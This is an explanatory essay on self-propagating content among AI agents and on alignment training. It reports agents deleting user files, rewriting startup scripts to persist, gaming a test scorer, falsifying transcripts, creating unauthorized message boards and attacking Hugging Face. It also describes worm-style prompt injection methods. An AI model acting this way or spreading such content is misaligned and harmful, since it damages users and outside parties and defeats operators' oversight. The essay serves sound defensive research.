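# Defenses against self-propagating AI content compared with alignment training

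## How harmful behavior can pass between AI agents as text

Self-propagating AI content is text or other data that leads the AI agents that take it up to pass it on to others. It may be an attacker's instruction, or a bad plan that one agent came up with on its own and others picked up from its notes. Alignment training defends against it by changing a model so that it pursues the aims its developers intend and refuses harmful ones. Propagation defenses leave the model unchanged and limit how far harmful content spreads among agents, by warning the agents, filtering what they read, recording where a text came from, leaving some agents unconnected, or isolating agents that seem to carry the content. Comparing the two approaches requires some understanding of how behavior passes from one agent to another when nobody retrains the second agent.

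### Weights and context

The text a large language model produces depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once the developer deploys the model. The context is everything the model can read as it writes: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own earlier steps, and any files, web pages or messages it has opened.

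An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. In a multi-agent system, the agent also exchanges messages and delegates work. Every turn adds text to the context, so the same weights can behave quite differently from one hour to the next. A model that has just read a style guide writes in that style, and one that has just read a colleague's half-finished plan may carry on with it. A sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's file reach the model as the same kind of input. Developers train models to give the user's sentence more authority, but models learn this distinction imperfectly.

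*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much conversation and reading can shift a model's positions while its weights stay the same. The researchers asked a model for its position, had it converse or read, and then asked the same question again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts. Models that looked up material for themselves changed their stated positions much less (1.7% for GPT-5). In tasks where choosing one tool over another implied a stance, the models' choices also shifted, though not always by the same amount as their stated positions. These results are from 2025 models, and changing an answer is far short of adopting a harmful plan and spreading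 it.

### One cycle of spread

Suppose a company runs a few hundred agents on separate programming tasks, and one of them gets stuck on a hard problem and sets out to fetch the restricted answers instead of solving it. That session is the seed. An attacker could also create a seed by planting an instruction in something the agent was going to read. The first agent writes its plan into a progress note and leaves the note in a folder that other agents can open. A second agent is exposed when it reads the note. It may ignore the plan or recognize it as out of bounds, but if it acts on the plan or passes it on, it has adopted it. If it then includes the shortcut in its own progress note, it has retransmitted the plan, and the cycle can repeat with a third agent. An affected session stops being a source when it drops the plan on its own, or when an operator shuts it down or resets it to a clean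 context.

Harmful content could pass between agents through almost any channel, not only a shared folder. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted content in one of six coding agents that shared a workspace and sent each other direct messages. In their other set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context. Content could survive that loss only through persistent memory, the files that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. When the content was in a file that the software loads into the system prompt at every start, 55% of the next attempts to pass it on succeeded, compared with 17% when it was elsewhere. In the latter case, the agent mostly overlooked or dismissed the content and did something else.

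Harmful behavior can spread between agents that have no direct contact. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants cannot contact each other. A poisoned report enters one assistant's memory, and the assistant later reproduces the content in a document it drafts. Its user sends the document to a colleague in the ordinary course of work, and the colleague's assistant reads it.

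Some channels between agents are unintended. Wu and colleagues examined how public test suites for agents run many tasks in parallel. In mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they started two supposedly separate software containers, wrote fresh markers in one and read them from the other, because both were on the same default network. They supplied the address themselves and used no model, so the test shows that a path exists, but not whether an agent would find it. Wu and colleagues also report that OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

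Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. These instructions don't need to copy themselves to succeed, since an attacker may only want one agent to leak one file. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared a self-replicating instruction with a version that lacked the copying step, in chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying version had difficulty getting past two agents. When all agents shared the full message history, copying mattered less, at least with GPT-4o, because the history already contained the instruction. For data theft in the longer chains, the non-copying version even did somewhat better, probably because reproducing the instruction gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. Although these models are long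 out of date, the same reasoning applies to other models, so self-copying matters most in systems that don't already distribute the text to every agent.

A model whose training left it with bad aims is a different case. Those aims are in the weights, so every copy has them from the start without reading anything, and a reset doesn't remove them. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. If fifty copies of one model make the same bad choice on similar tasks, the result looks like an outbreak even though nothing passed between them. Wu and colleagues therefore want experiments to track which session read which fragment and what that session then did. The two cases also overlap, because a model's own deviation is one way a seed arises.

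### The epidemic model

The September 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues uses the mathematics of infectious disease to describe how harmful behavior spreads. It places each session, meaning one agent working with one context, in one of four states. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has received harmful content but has not acted on it or passed it on. An infected session acts on the content and can pass it on. A recovered session is back to normal or contained, either because the agent corrected itself or because someone quarantined or reset the session. Since the state belongs to the session, two copies of the same model can be in different states at the same time.

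The model treats the arrival of seeds separately from their spread. Let p be the chance that a clean session goes wrong of its own accord at a single decision, and let M be the number of such decisions that the whole population makes in some period. One decision passes without incident with probability 1 − p, and all M of them do with probability (1 − p)^M. The chance of at least one seed is therefore

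1 − (1 − p)^M

which is close to M times p as long as that product is small. M counts decisions rather than agents, so a modest number of agents working for a long time supplies a great many opportunities. Wu and colleagues let p differ from one decision to the next, in which case a product of unequal terms takes the place of the power. They also assume that the decisions are roughly independent, and copies of one model working from similar prompts are not. Shared causes would tend to bunch the failures, with longer quiet stretches and then several seeds at once.

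What happens after a seed depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further sessions that one infected session infects in a population not yet exposed:

R₀ = λq / γ

Here λ (lambda) is the contact rate, the number of other sessions that an infected session reaches with its content in a given time, such as an hour. The adoption probability q is the chance that a session takes up the content when exposed to it. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the rate at which infected sessions stop spreading the content, so a session stays infectious for 1/γ on average. Dividing λ by γ gives the number of exposures one infected session causes before it stops, and multiplying by q gives the number of new infections, R₀. If R₀ is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and one seed leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R₀) infected sessions, including the seed, which is two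 at an R₀ of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. If R₀ is above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, though the spread from any particular seed may still die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold differently, noting that content tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/q others.

Real populations mix different kinds of models, so a table called the next-generation matrix replaces the single formula. Each entry gives the average number of sessions of one type that an infected session of the same or another type will infect. R₀ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of types has stabilized. An average over the whole population can mislead, because a small group of susceptible agents whose members talk mostly to each other can push R₀ above 1 on its own. This happens if each infected member infects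 more than one other member, however resistant the rest of the population is.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) presents a second model, which follows a single false claim through a network and calculates the adoption term from two rates. Exposed agents adopt the claim at one rate and reject it before repeating it at the other, and q is the adoption rate divided by the sum of the two. Agents can also check the claim in advance, which leaves fewer of them susceptible, and agents that have received a correction can lose it and become susceptible again.

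Wu and colleagues tested a transmission path and the behavior of recipients separately, and they state that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and R₀ requires experiments on whole instrumented populations. They do not claim to have observed an outbreak. For now, the model is mostly useful for clarifying what each defense is supposed to do.

### Which quantity each defense changes

| Defense | Aim | How it would work |
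|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Lower p and q, raise γ | Fewer deviations on ordinary work, refusal of harmful plans that arrive from others, and abandonment of a bad plan after adopting it |
| Warnings in an agent's instructions | Lower q | The agent is on its guard against content that asks for its own copying |
| Sanitization (removing, rewriting or blocking suspect instructions) | Lower q or λ | A cleaned text has less influence, and a blocked text never arrives |
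| Provenance tracking (recording where content came from and through whom it passed) | Lower q | Text from another agent carries less authority than text from the user |
| Firebreak (a deliberate gap or restricted link between groups) | Lower λ | Content cannot cross from one group to the other |
| Quarantine and reset | Raise γ | An infected session stops being a source sooner |
| Monitoring | Raise γ | Operators find the infected session earlier |

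Most of this map follows directly from the model, but Wu and colleagues say that the effect of each measure needs its own test. Alignment training and defenses against spread also overlap, because both can change q. A developer can train a model to distrust plans inherited from other agents, and an operator can put a warning in front of a model that never had such training. Training for good behavior on ordinary tasks mainly addresses the seed probability p. The argument for separate defenses against spread starts from the fact that R₀ does not depend on p.

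Knowing for certain which agent sent a message does not help much if that agent is itself infected, a limit of provenance that the table does not show. Wu and colleagues therefore want the recipient to seek fresh authorization for any consequential action, even if the history it inherits appears to permit that action.

Niu and colleagues show that whether cutting links lowers λ depends on how agents divide their communication. If every link carries a fixed amount of traffic, R₀ rises with the number of links, so removing some lowers it. If every sender instead divides a fixed total among its recipients, and all agents are equally susceptible, the number of links doesn't affect R₀, because with fewer links each one carries more. Cutting links may therefore achieve less than one would expect from the network diagram if agents can send the same volume to whomever they can still reach. Niu and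 colleagues tested the first case with six instances of Grok 4.3. As each agent's neighbors increased from two to five, the average number that accepted a planted falsehood from the first agent rose from 0.667 to 1.667, while the share of exposed neighbors accepting it stayed at a third. The instances were given reliability scores and followed them in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how gullible such agents are without the scores.

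In the same model, links also improve accuracy, because each agent takes a majority vote over its own judgment and its neighbors'. Reaching a given accuracy requires a minimum number of neighbors. If that minimum already pushes R₀ to 1 or above, no arrangement of the network is both accurate enough and safe from spread, so q or γ has to change instead. This result assumes that neighbors' errors are independent and that each link carries a fixed amount of traffic. Copies of one AI model probably make correlated errors, in which case extra links improve accuracy less than the result predicts.

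### Where the comparison with disease is weak

Unlike the hosts of a biological virus, AI agents can rephrase what they pass on. When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideological content down a chain of up to ten agents, each tended to restate it in its own words, and many messages became milder and easier for the agents to accept. In one chain, a call for AI rights lost its political position and became a general practice of treating other agents with respect. The milder content spread about as well as the original, so a count of infected agents would not have shown that the harm was disappearing. Rewording can also stop the spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, content that assistants had to carry from memory degraded at every step, and the main version of the attack relied on an outside service to restore it. The formula for R₀ uses a single q, but along a real chain q would change from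 one agent to the next, usually falling unless something preserves the wording.

Recovery means less here than in medicine, because a reset session is susceptible again. The reset erases anything the session might have learned from the episode along with the content, and the model's weights recorded neither. The content can also return after a reset. In the experiments with wiped contexts it came back from the agent's own files, so an operator who clears the conversation but leaves the memory in place has probably achieved very little. Resistance can also spread as text, which has no close parallel in disease. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw agents that carried a warning persuade infected agents to rewrite their files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the content in its own startup file, refused it, deleted it and alerted the agent it was supposed to infect.

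That last case points to a larger difficulty with the epidemic formula, which treats each exposure as an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. Recipients reason about what they receive, so the chance can vary. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. As more peers accepted the claim, the probability stayed low at first, rose steeply around a threshold and then leveled off. For a plausible claim, the threshold was three endorsements from experts or about nine from unreliable sources. Agents instructed to be highly skeptical never accepted any claim.

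Sociologists call this pattern complex contagion, since one contact is seldom enough and several reinforce each other. A population could have an R₀ near zero when estimated from a single seed, yet the behavior could still spread widely if a handful of seeds appeared close together, as they would if copies of one model had correlated failures. The shape of the network also matters. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas that held the number of links constant, claims reached 67% of agents on average in tightly clustered networks and 43% in nearly random ones. A thin link between two clusters may therefore be less dangerous than the simple model implies, and a close-knit team more dangerous.

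Agreement was also much harder to undo than to create. After agents that permanently held a claim had led the whole population to accept it, removing those agents did not end the belief. The gap between the pressure needed to start a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims. These results come from two small open models (Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B) giving one-word answers about weather and commuting times, so they may not carry over to frontier agents doing real work. If they do, quarantining the original source after a group has accepted a bad plan will not make the group abandon it, and operators would have to reset or correct most of its members at about the same time.

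## What experiments and incidents show about spread

Lee and Tiwari demonstrated spread early, in 2024, by sending a self-copying instruction down chains of agents. The experiments of 2026 use newer models with files, tools, memory and often other work to do, so an agent can overlook an instruction, get distracted from it or report it. Harmful content still spreads among such agents, but the rate varies a great deal with the model, what the content asks for and what the agent was doing when it arrived. In one large incident outside the laboratory, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that a few of them had begun, though this incident is harder to interpret than any of the experiments.

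### Ideas planted in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave each of their six coding agents 30 turns to work through a queue of programming tasks. One agent had the planted text in its system prompt and could only send private messages to the others. The other five had ordinary instructions and tools for editing files and running commands. A separate language model had revised the planted text over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore show how well content can spread when it has been selected for spreading, and an average bad message would presumably spread much less.

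The researchers judged infection from each agent's private memory file. Near the end, they told every agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered to it. A judge model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. They had also tried scoring whole transcripts and questioning agents afterwards, but the results were noisy. The memory test can also miss infections, since DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on one of the ideas apparently because it was bad at using its memory file.

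Two of the planted ideas were benign (the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). The benign ideas spread much more easily. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Agents in the Gemini teams abandoned their assigned work, wrote manifestos into shared files and changed startup scripts so that the idea would persist. They also discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined. More dangerous actions were rare. In one trial out of 20, an agent probed the cloud machine it was running on.

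The researchers also tried a version in which the first agent could reach only one teammate, and that teammate could reach the rest. Few agents adopted the content, because it usually got no further than the second agent. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent agent persuading five others. A high count of infected agents in such a team is weak evidence that the content would keep spreading along a long chain of agents.

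### Harmful actions passed along a chain

The chain experiments directly tested spread over longer chains of agents, which met in pairs and then lost their context. Each agent had ten turns per meeting, and infected agents went on to meet new partners. At each step, the researchers divided a fixed number of pairings evenly among the agents infected in the previous step. They measured the transmission rate as the share of new partners infected at that step.

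Besides ideologies, the researchers planted instructions for specific actions: save a cryptocurrency advertisement, secretly alter a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, delete files from the user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second step, the transmission rate stayed roughly constant because agents mostly copied these instructions word for word, rather than restating them as they did with ideologies.

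Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on a harmful ideology in these chains, but it did pass on the instruction to delete files once the researchers found wording that made the deletion seem routine and useful. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible as Haiku to the harmful actions. A model that rejects openly bad aims may still carry out a harmful act when given an ordinary reason for it. However, content asking agents to send out secrets failed completely on Haiku despite repeated attempts, and had only some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

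Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted everything, including harmless content that asked to be copied. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well, but less so when its identity file (the file loaded into the system prompt at every start) was empty. Both models objected to the self-copying itself. The researchers had selected the content for its success on Haiku, so the rates on some other models may be low partly because the content was not tailored to them. This doesn't explain Sonnet's resistance, because the researchers also selected content using Sonnet and still could hardly get even the first agent to accept it. All four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or held fellowships there, so a replication by another group would be useful.

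Infected agents passed the content on in 55% of attempts when it was in their identity file and 17% when it was elsewhere. The difference came mostly from carriers not trying to spread the content, or trying too weakly, which happened in 23% of attempts when it was in the identity file and 68% when it was elsewhere. Recipients rejected it in 22% and 14% of attempts, respectively. About 88% of infected agents stored the content in the identity file, so the average success rate across all carriers was roughly one in two. At that rate, content would tend to keep spreading wherever an infected agent meets more than two uninfected agents before somebody removes the content from it.

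That estimate applies to agents with little else to do. Those with a coding task spread the content less, mainly because they turned to leftover project files and didn't return to it. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network. A vivid persona gave no protection. An agent playing a pirate still adopted the instructions, in pirate dialect.

The most effective protection was a paragraph added to the identity file. It told agents that self-spreading patterns exist and to refuse requests to do something and pass it on. The researchers wrote it in one attempt, and it completely stopped the harmful actions from spreading. They then ran their selection process against agents that had the warning, using only Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidate texts, nothing had spread past the first recipient. A few recipients carried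 out the action but refused to pass it on.

The warning probably works so well because every text that spread in these chains contained an open request to be copied onward, which the warning tells agents to look for. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might get around it. They did not test content that spreads without such a request, like a colleague's note about a shortcut that really works.

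### A worm in widely used agent software

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents, with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The chain experiments imitated parts of it, but in *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the unmodified program on an isolated network. They tried to infect agents by three routes (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message) with three harmful payloads: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its resources, and executing commands from a remote server. They ran 2,250 trials across five models.

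The study counted an agent as infected only if it saved the content in its permanent configuration, acted on it when it next started, and passed it to other agents without further help from the attacker. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those that used an add-on package, a route that worked against all five models. Infection chains reached up to five steps. They weakened mostly because the models garbled the text when reproducing it, whereas a link to a web page or package stays the same however many agents pass it on. An adapted version of the attack did about as well against Hermes Agent, an independently developed program.

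The 63% is probably higher than the probability that a single exposure leads to adoption, because the attack procedure allowed repeated attempts and follow-up messages when a target did not comply at first. Estimating the reproduction number would also require contact and recovery rates. The trials show that a complete infection cycle works in widely used software. OpenClaw's built-in option to run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, stopped the attack completely. But in the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, operators had not turned on the controls that could break the cycle.

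### Spread through shared documents

The agents in these experiments could contact each other directly, but in *Share-Borne AI Virus* a poisoned report travels only in documents that people pass to colleagues. The researchers simulated 36 groups of three to twelve people, each with an OpenClaw assistant, over 10 to 20 time steps. The report infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The models differed more in how far the content then spread. It reached a fourth assistant in succession in 24% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% with Kimi-K2.6, 61% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

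Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers used a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which treats a chain still active at the end as incomplete instead of failed. They also fitted a simpler model with a constant chance c that a chain continues for one more step. If S(1) is the share of runs in which the report infects anyone, the share that reaches step h is

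S(h) = S(1) × c^(h − 1)

The estimate of c was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 0.71, the number of surviving chains halves every two steps. At 0.98, halving would take more than 30 steps, which is an extrapolation because no chain in the simulations was nearly that long. c isn't a reproduction number, because it only describes whether a chain continues, not how many branches it has.

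The main limit on spread was how often clean assistants read infected documents. An assistant that read one usually took up the content (69% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. Infected assistants often left the content out of what they wrote, which kept the number of infected documents down.

The researchers also ran three larger simulations, each with 30 people and three poisoned documents. The content reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with chains up to eight steps long. The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, whereas an unhindered epidemic would have grown exponentially. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, the closest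 this literature comes to a measured reproduction number above 1. But the researchers scheduled who would read what, and designed the schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor trivially reach everyone. The figure therefore depends on the schedule as well as the models, and can't be applied to a real office.

The spread was also uneven, which the average does not show. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in that run. In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. With spread this uneven, most introductions of harmful content would die out and a few would spread widely, so a handful of tests without an outbreak would be poor evidence of safety. Clearing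 an assistant's memory also achieves little while an infectious document is still in circulation.

These results depend on the outside service that restored the content to full strength at each step. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that service, the content reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. The researchers also worked harder on some models than on others, needing 4,002 trial jobs to find content that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna and 109 for the easiest model. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. They infer that stronger models make such attacks more expensive but not impossible. That is plausible, but it rests largely on the one case of Luna, where a long search eventually succeeded.

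### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with tens of thousands of users at its peak. Because it seems a natural place for self-propagating content, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation and planted their content in posts instead of direct messages. The selection process that had worked in the chain produced nothing that spread. Agents trusted posts less than messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted one. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's reposts were too diluted to infect another. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware that rewrote the agent's identity file, so that spread no longer depended on persuading the agent.

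They also searched about 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, collected up to March 18, 2026. Removing the posts about one heavily spammed token left about 700,000. Keyword searches and a judge model then narrowed these to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed meant to spread something. In almost every cluster of related posts, one account or a few accounts had written nearly all of the posts.

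In the clearest case, seven accounts posted at matching intervals, asking other agents to write in a particular forum and repeat the request. Some agents complied, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and the researchers found no sign that any agent had picked up the request from one that complied. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular among humans, who may have brought their own agents to it, and agents other than the promoter made fewer than ten posts with its installation instructions.

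Attempts to spread self-propagating content are common. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on Moltbook within 72 hours that carried instructions aimed at AI readers. A separate search by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that hardly any such attempts led to a chain of infections. However, its keywords picked out explicit requests to share or obey, so it could have missed subtler content, and public posts don't show what agents kept in their private files. Posters may also have made little effort to get content to spread from agent to agent, because they can reach every agent on an open network by posting a message many times.

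### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. No outsider had planted content to prompt the break-in. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had made for themselves.

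OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a service they all used, and one of them started the main message board on the evening of July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By July 13, about 1,200 had used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

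Most of the discussion was about how to fool the test's automatic scorer, and the agents organized the work among themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little left to gain on their own tasks to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' scores but help the group.

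On July 11 one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced the finding and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 eventually took part. METR examined the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined, some perhaps only briefly. The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

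Agents did not adopt everything on the board equally. They also shared a method for falsifying parts of their own transcripts, and METR found clear signs of its use in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests. Activity fell sharply on July 12, after a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. By then, the attack had also revealed little about the scorer. Because so many runs ended, the episode provides no estimate of how quickly agents would have given up on their own.

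### Contagion or a common cause

Seven hundred agents joined the attack within days. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies had similar tasks and frustrations, so many of them could have reached the same idea independently.

Some of the behavior clearly arose more than once. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the agents' use of messages to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time they built up an earlier message board. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after agents had compromised it, and resumed its tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had a new board, in a different form. METR found that another board had been active about five hours before the main one appeared.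 The interest in Hugging Face also had a precedent, since an agent in a training run in May had looked there for a missing file.

OpenAI also reports that the agents that created the July board were trained while the earlier board was available. Training may have taught the model that looking for other agents is useful. If so, part of what carried over from May to July was stored in the model's weights rather than in text. This is an inference from the dates, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

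Independent discovery is a much weaker explanation for the attack itself, where text from some agents plainly changed what others did. On the board, the agents shared the credentials and techniques they used, so most participants did not have to find these themselves. METR's reconstructed timeline shows hundreds of agents changing direction soon after the key post, and agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly.

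It is harder to tell how much the agents' behavior changed, because the investigators had no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's data cover only those that used the board, so we can't tell how often similar agents tried something comparable without it. The figure of over 90% describes agents that had already spent hours on a board largely devoted to cheating, and the probability of adoption could be much lower for a fresh copy of the same model. Running the model on the same impossible tasks with no board, or with a board that contained only harmless posts, would provide a comparison, but METR could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from use.

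On the available evidence, the common cause probably produced the first offenders and also made the others ready to follow them, and the particular plan came from the board. In terms of the epidemic model, the seed probability and the adoption probability were both high for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behavior wasn't confined to one set of weights, although the two models come from the same company and may well have much of their training in common.

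METR's counts of agents and messages are firmer than its accounts of what the agents were doing and why. The investigators estimate that their transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The accounts depend much more on AI analysis, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts and three people had only six days to review them. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

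Content also spread differently on the board than in the experiments. Any agent that found the board could read every post, and much of what agents posted was simply useful to others who wanted to cheat. A warning against messages that ask to be passed on might therefore have done little to stop the spread.

OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been creating unauthorized message boards of several kinds since at least May, and METR mentions similar reports about other companies' agents. The public wiki that Wu and colleagues mention seems to be another instance. It is evidence that agents will use a channel nobody set up for them, but it doesn't show how many readers adopted what they found there.

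### Laboratory, simulation and deployment

The laboratory evidence is strongest on cause and effect. Papadopoulos et al. and Zhang et al. planted the content themselves and followed it from one agent to the next, which shows that text alone can carry a harmful instruction through several agents. Their infection rates are a much less reliable guide to ordinary use, because the attackers could refine their content over many attempts and, in the chain experiments, the agents usually started with no task and a partner waiting to talk.

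Only simulations have so far produced figures for whole populations, such as the 1.3 to 2.1 further infections in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. That study ran its assistants on real models but invented the people, the documents and the timing of every hand-off.

There is less evidence from deployment. Moltbook, the largest public network of agents that anyone has searched for such content, had many attempts but no confirmed chain. The Hugging Face attack damaged a real company, but the agents were in an internal test, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its public products. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites a September 2026 note in which OpenAI reported that prompt injections that copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages had emerged during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The self-copying text arose without researchers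 setting out to build a worm, which makes the lack of a confirmed outbreak among deployed agents somewhat less reassuring.

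## The case for relying on alignment training

Text has no effect until an agent acts on it or repeats it. Someone who would put nearly all the effort into alignment training, and little into the network, can build on this fact as follows:

1. Harmful content does nothing unless an agent adopts it.
2. Whether an agent adopts it depends on the dispositions the agent acquired in training.
3. A well-trained agent therefore neither starts harmful behavior nor relays it.
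4. The agent's resistance is in its weights, so it goes wherever the agent goes, including into networks that nobody has mapped.

Alignment training has its clearest advantage at the last step. An operator can filter a channel or cut a link only after finding it. OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, but they made themselves a message board. Models disposed to refuse to attack an outside company would not have carried out the attack, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had noticed the board. Alignment training is also the only defense that can lower both the seed probability p and the adoption probability q and raise the recovery rate γ.

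There is good evidence for the second premise. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, models differed sharply in how readily they adopted the same texts. But a short warning in the agents' instructions also made a large difference, with no change to the weights, so training alone doesn't determine what an agent will adopt. A supporter of alignment training can answer that the warning works only because training taught the model to heed it.

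Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that much of the necessary work is already under way. A harmful payload has to get the recipient to do something it was trained to refuse, so it is in effect a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model past its safety training. Developers work on resisting jailbreaks for reasons unrelated to spread, and each improvement should also lower q for harmful content. This would explain why the harmful ideologies in the experiments spread less well than the benign ones. The argument applies less well to disguised harm, because better values don't correct factual errors. The text that got Haiku to delete a user's files, for example, misstated whose files they were.

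### How the training works

Developers use several kinds of training together, so results for a finished model rarely show what any one of them contributed.

Training on written principles starts from a document, which some developers call a constitution, describing how the model should behave. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022), the model drafts an answer, criticizes it in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained tries out answers and shifts toward those that score well. Character training uses similar tools to instill traits such as honesty. The main target is p, because developers hope that a model with settled values will act on those values in situations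 they never foresaw.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) eleven different personas in this way. These personas held up better against hostile prompts than personas set only by a system prompt. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes at release), Anthropic reports that the model follows its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative.

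Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason explicitly about a safety specification before it answers. The developer shows a model the relevant rules along with a request and collects answers whose reasoning applies the rules. A judge model discards the poor ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a judge model given the rules scores new answers. The method should help more with unfamiliar cases than training on examples of good answers alone, because the model has learned the rules and the reasons for applying them.

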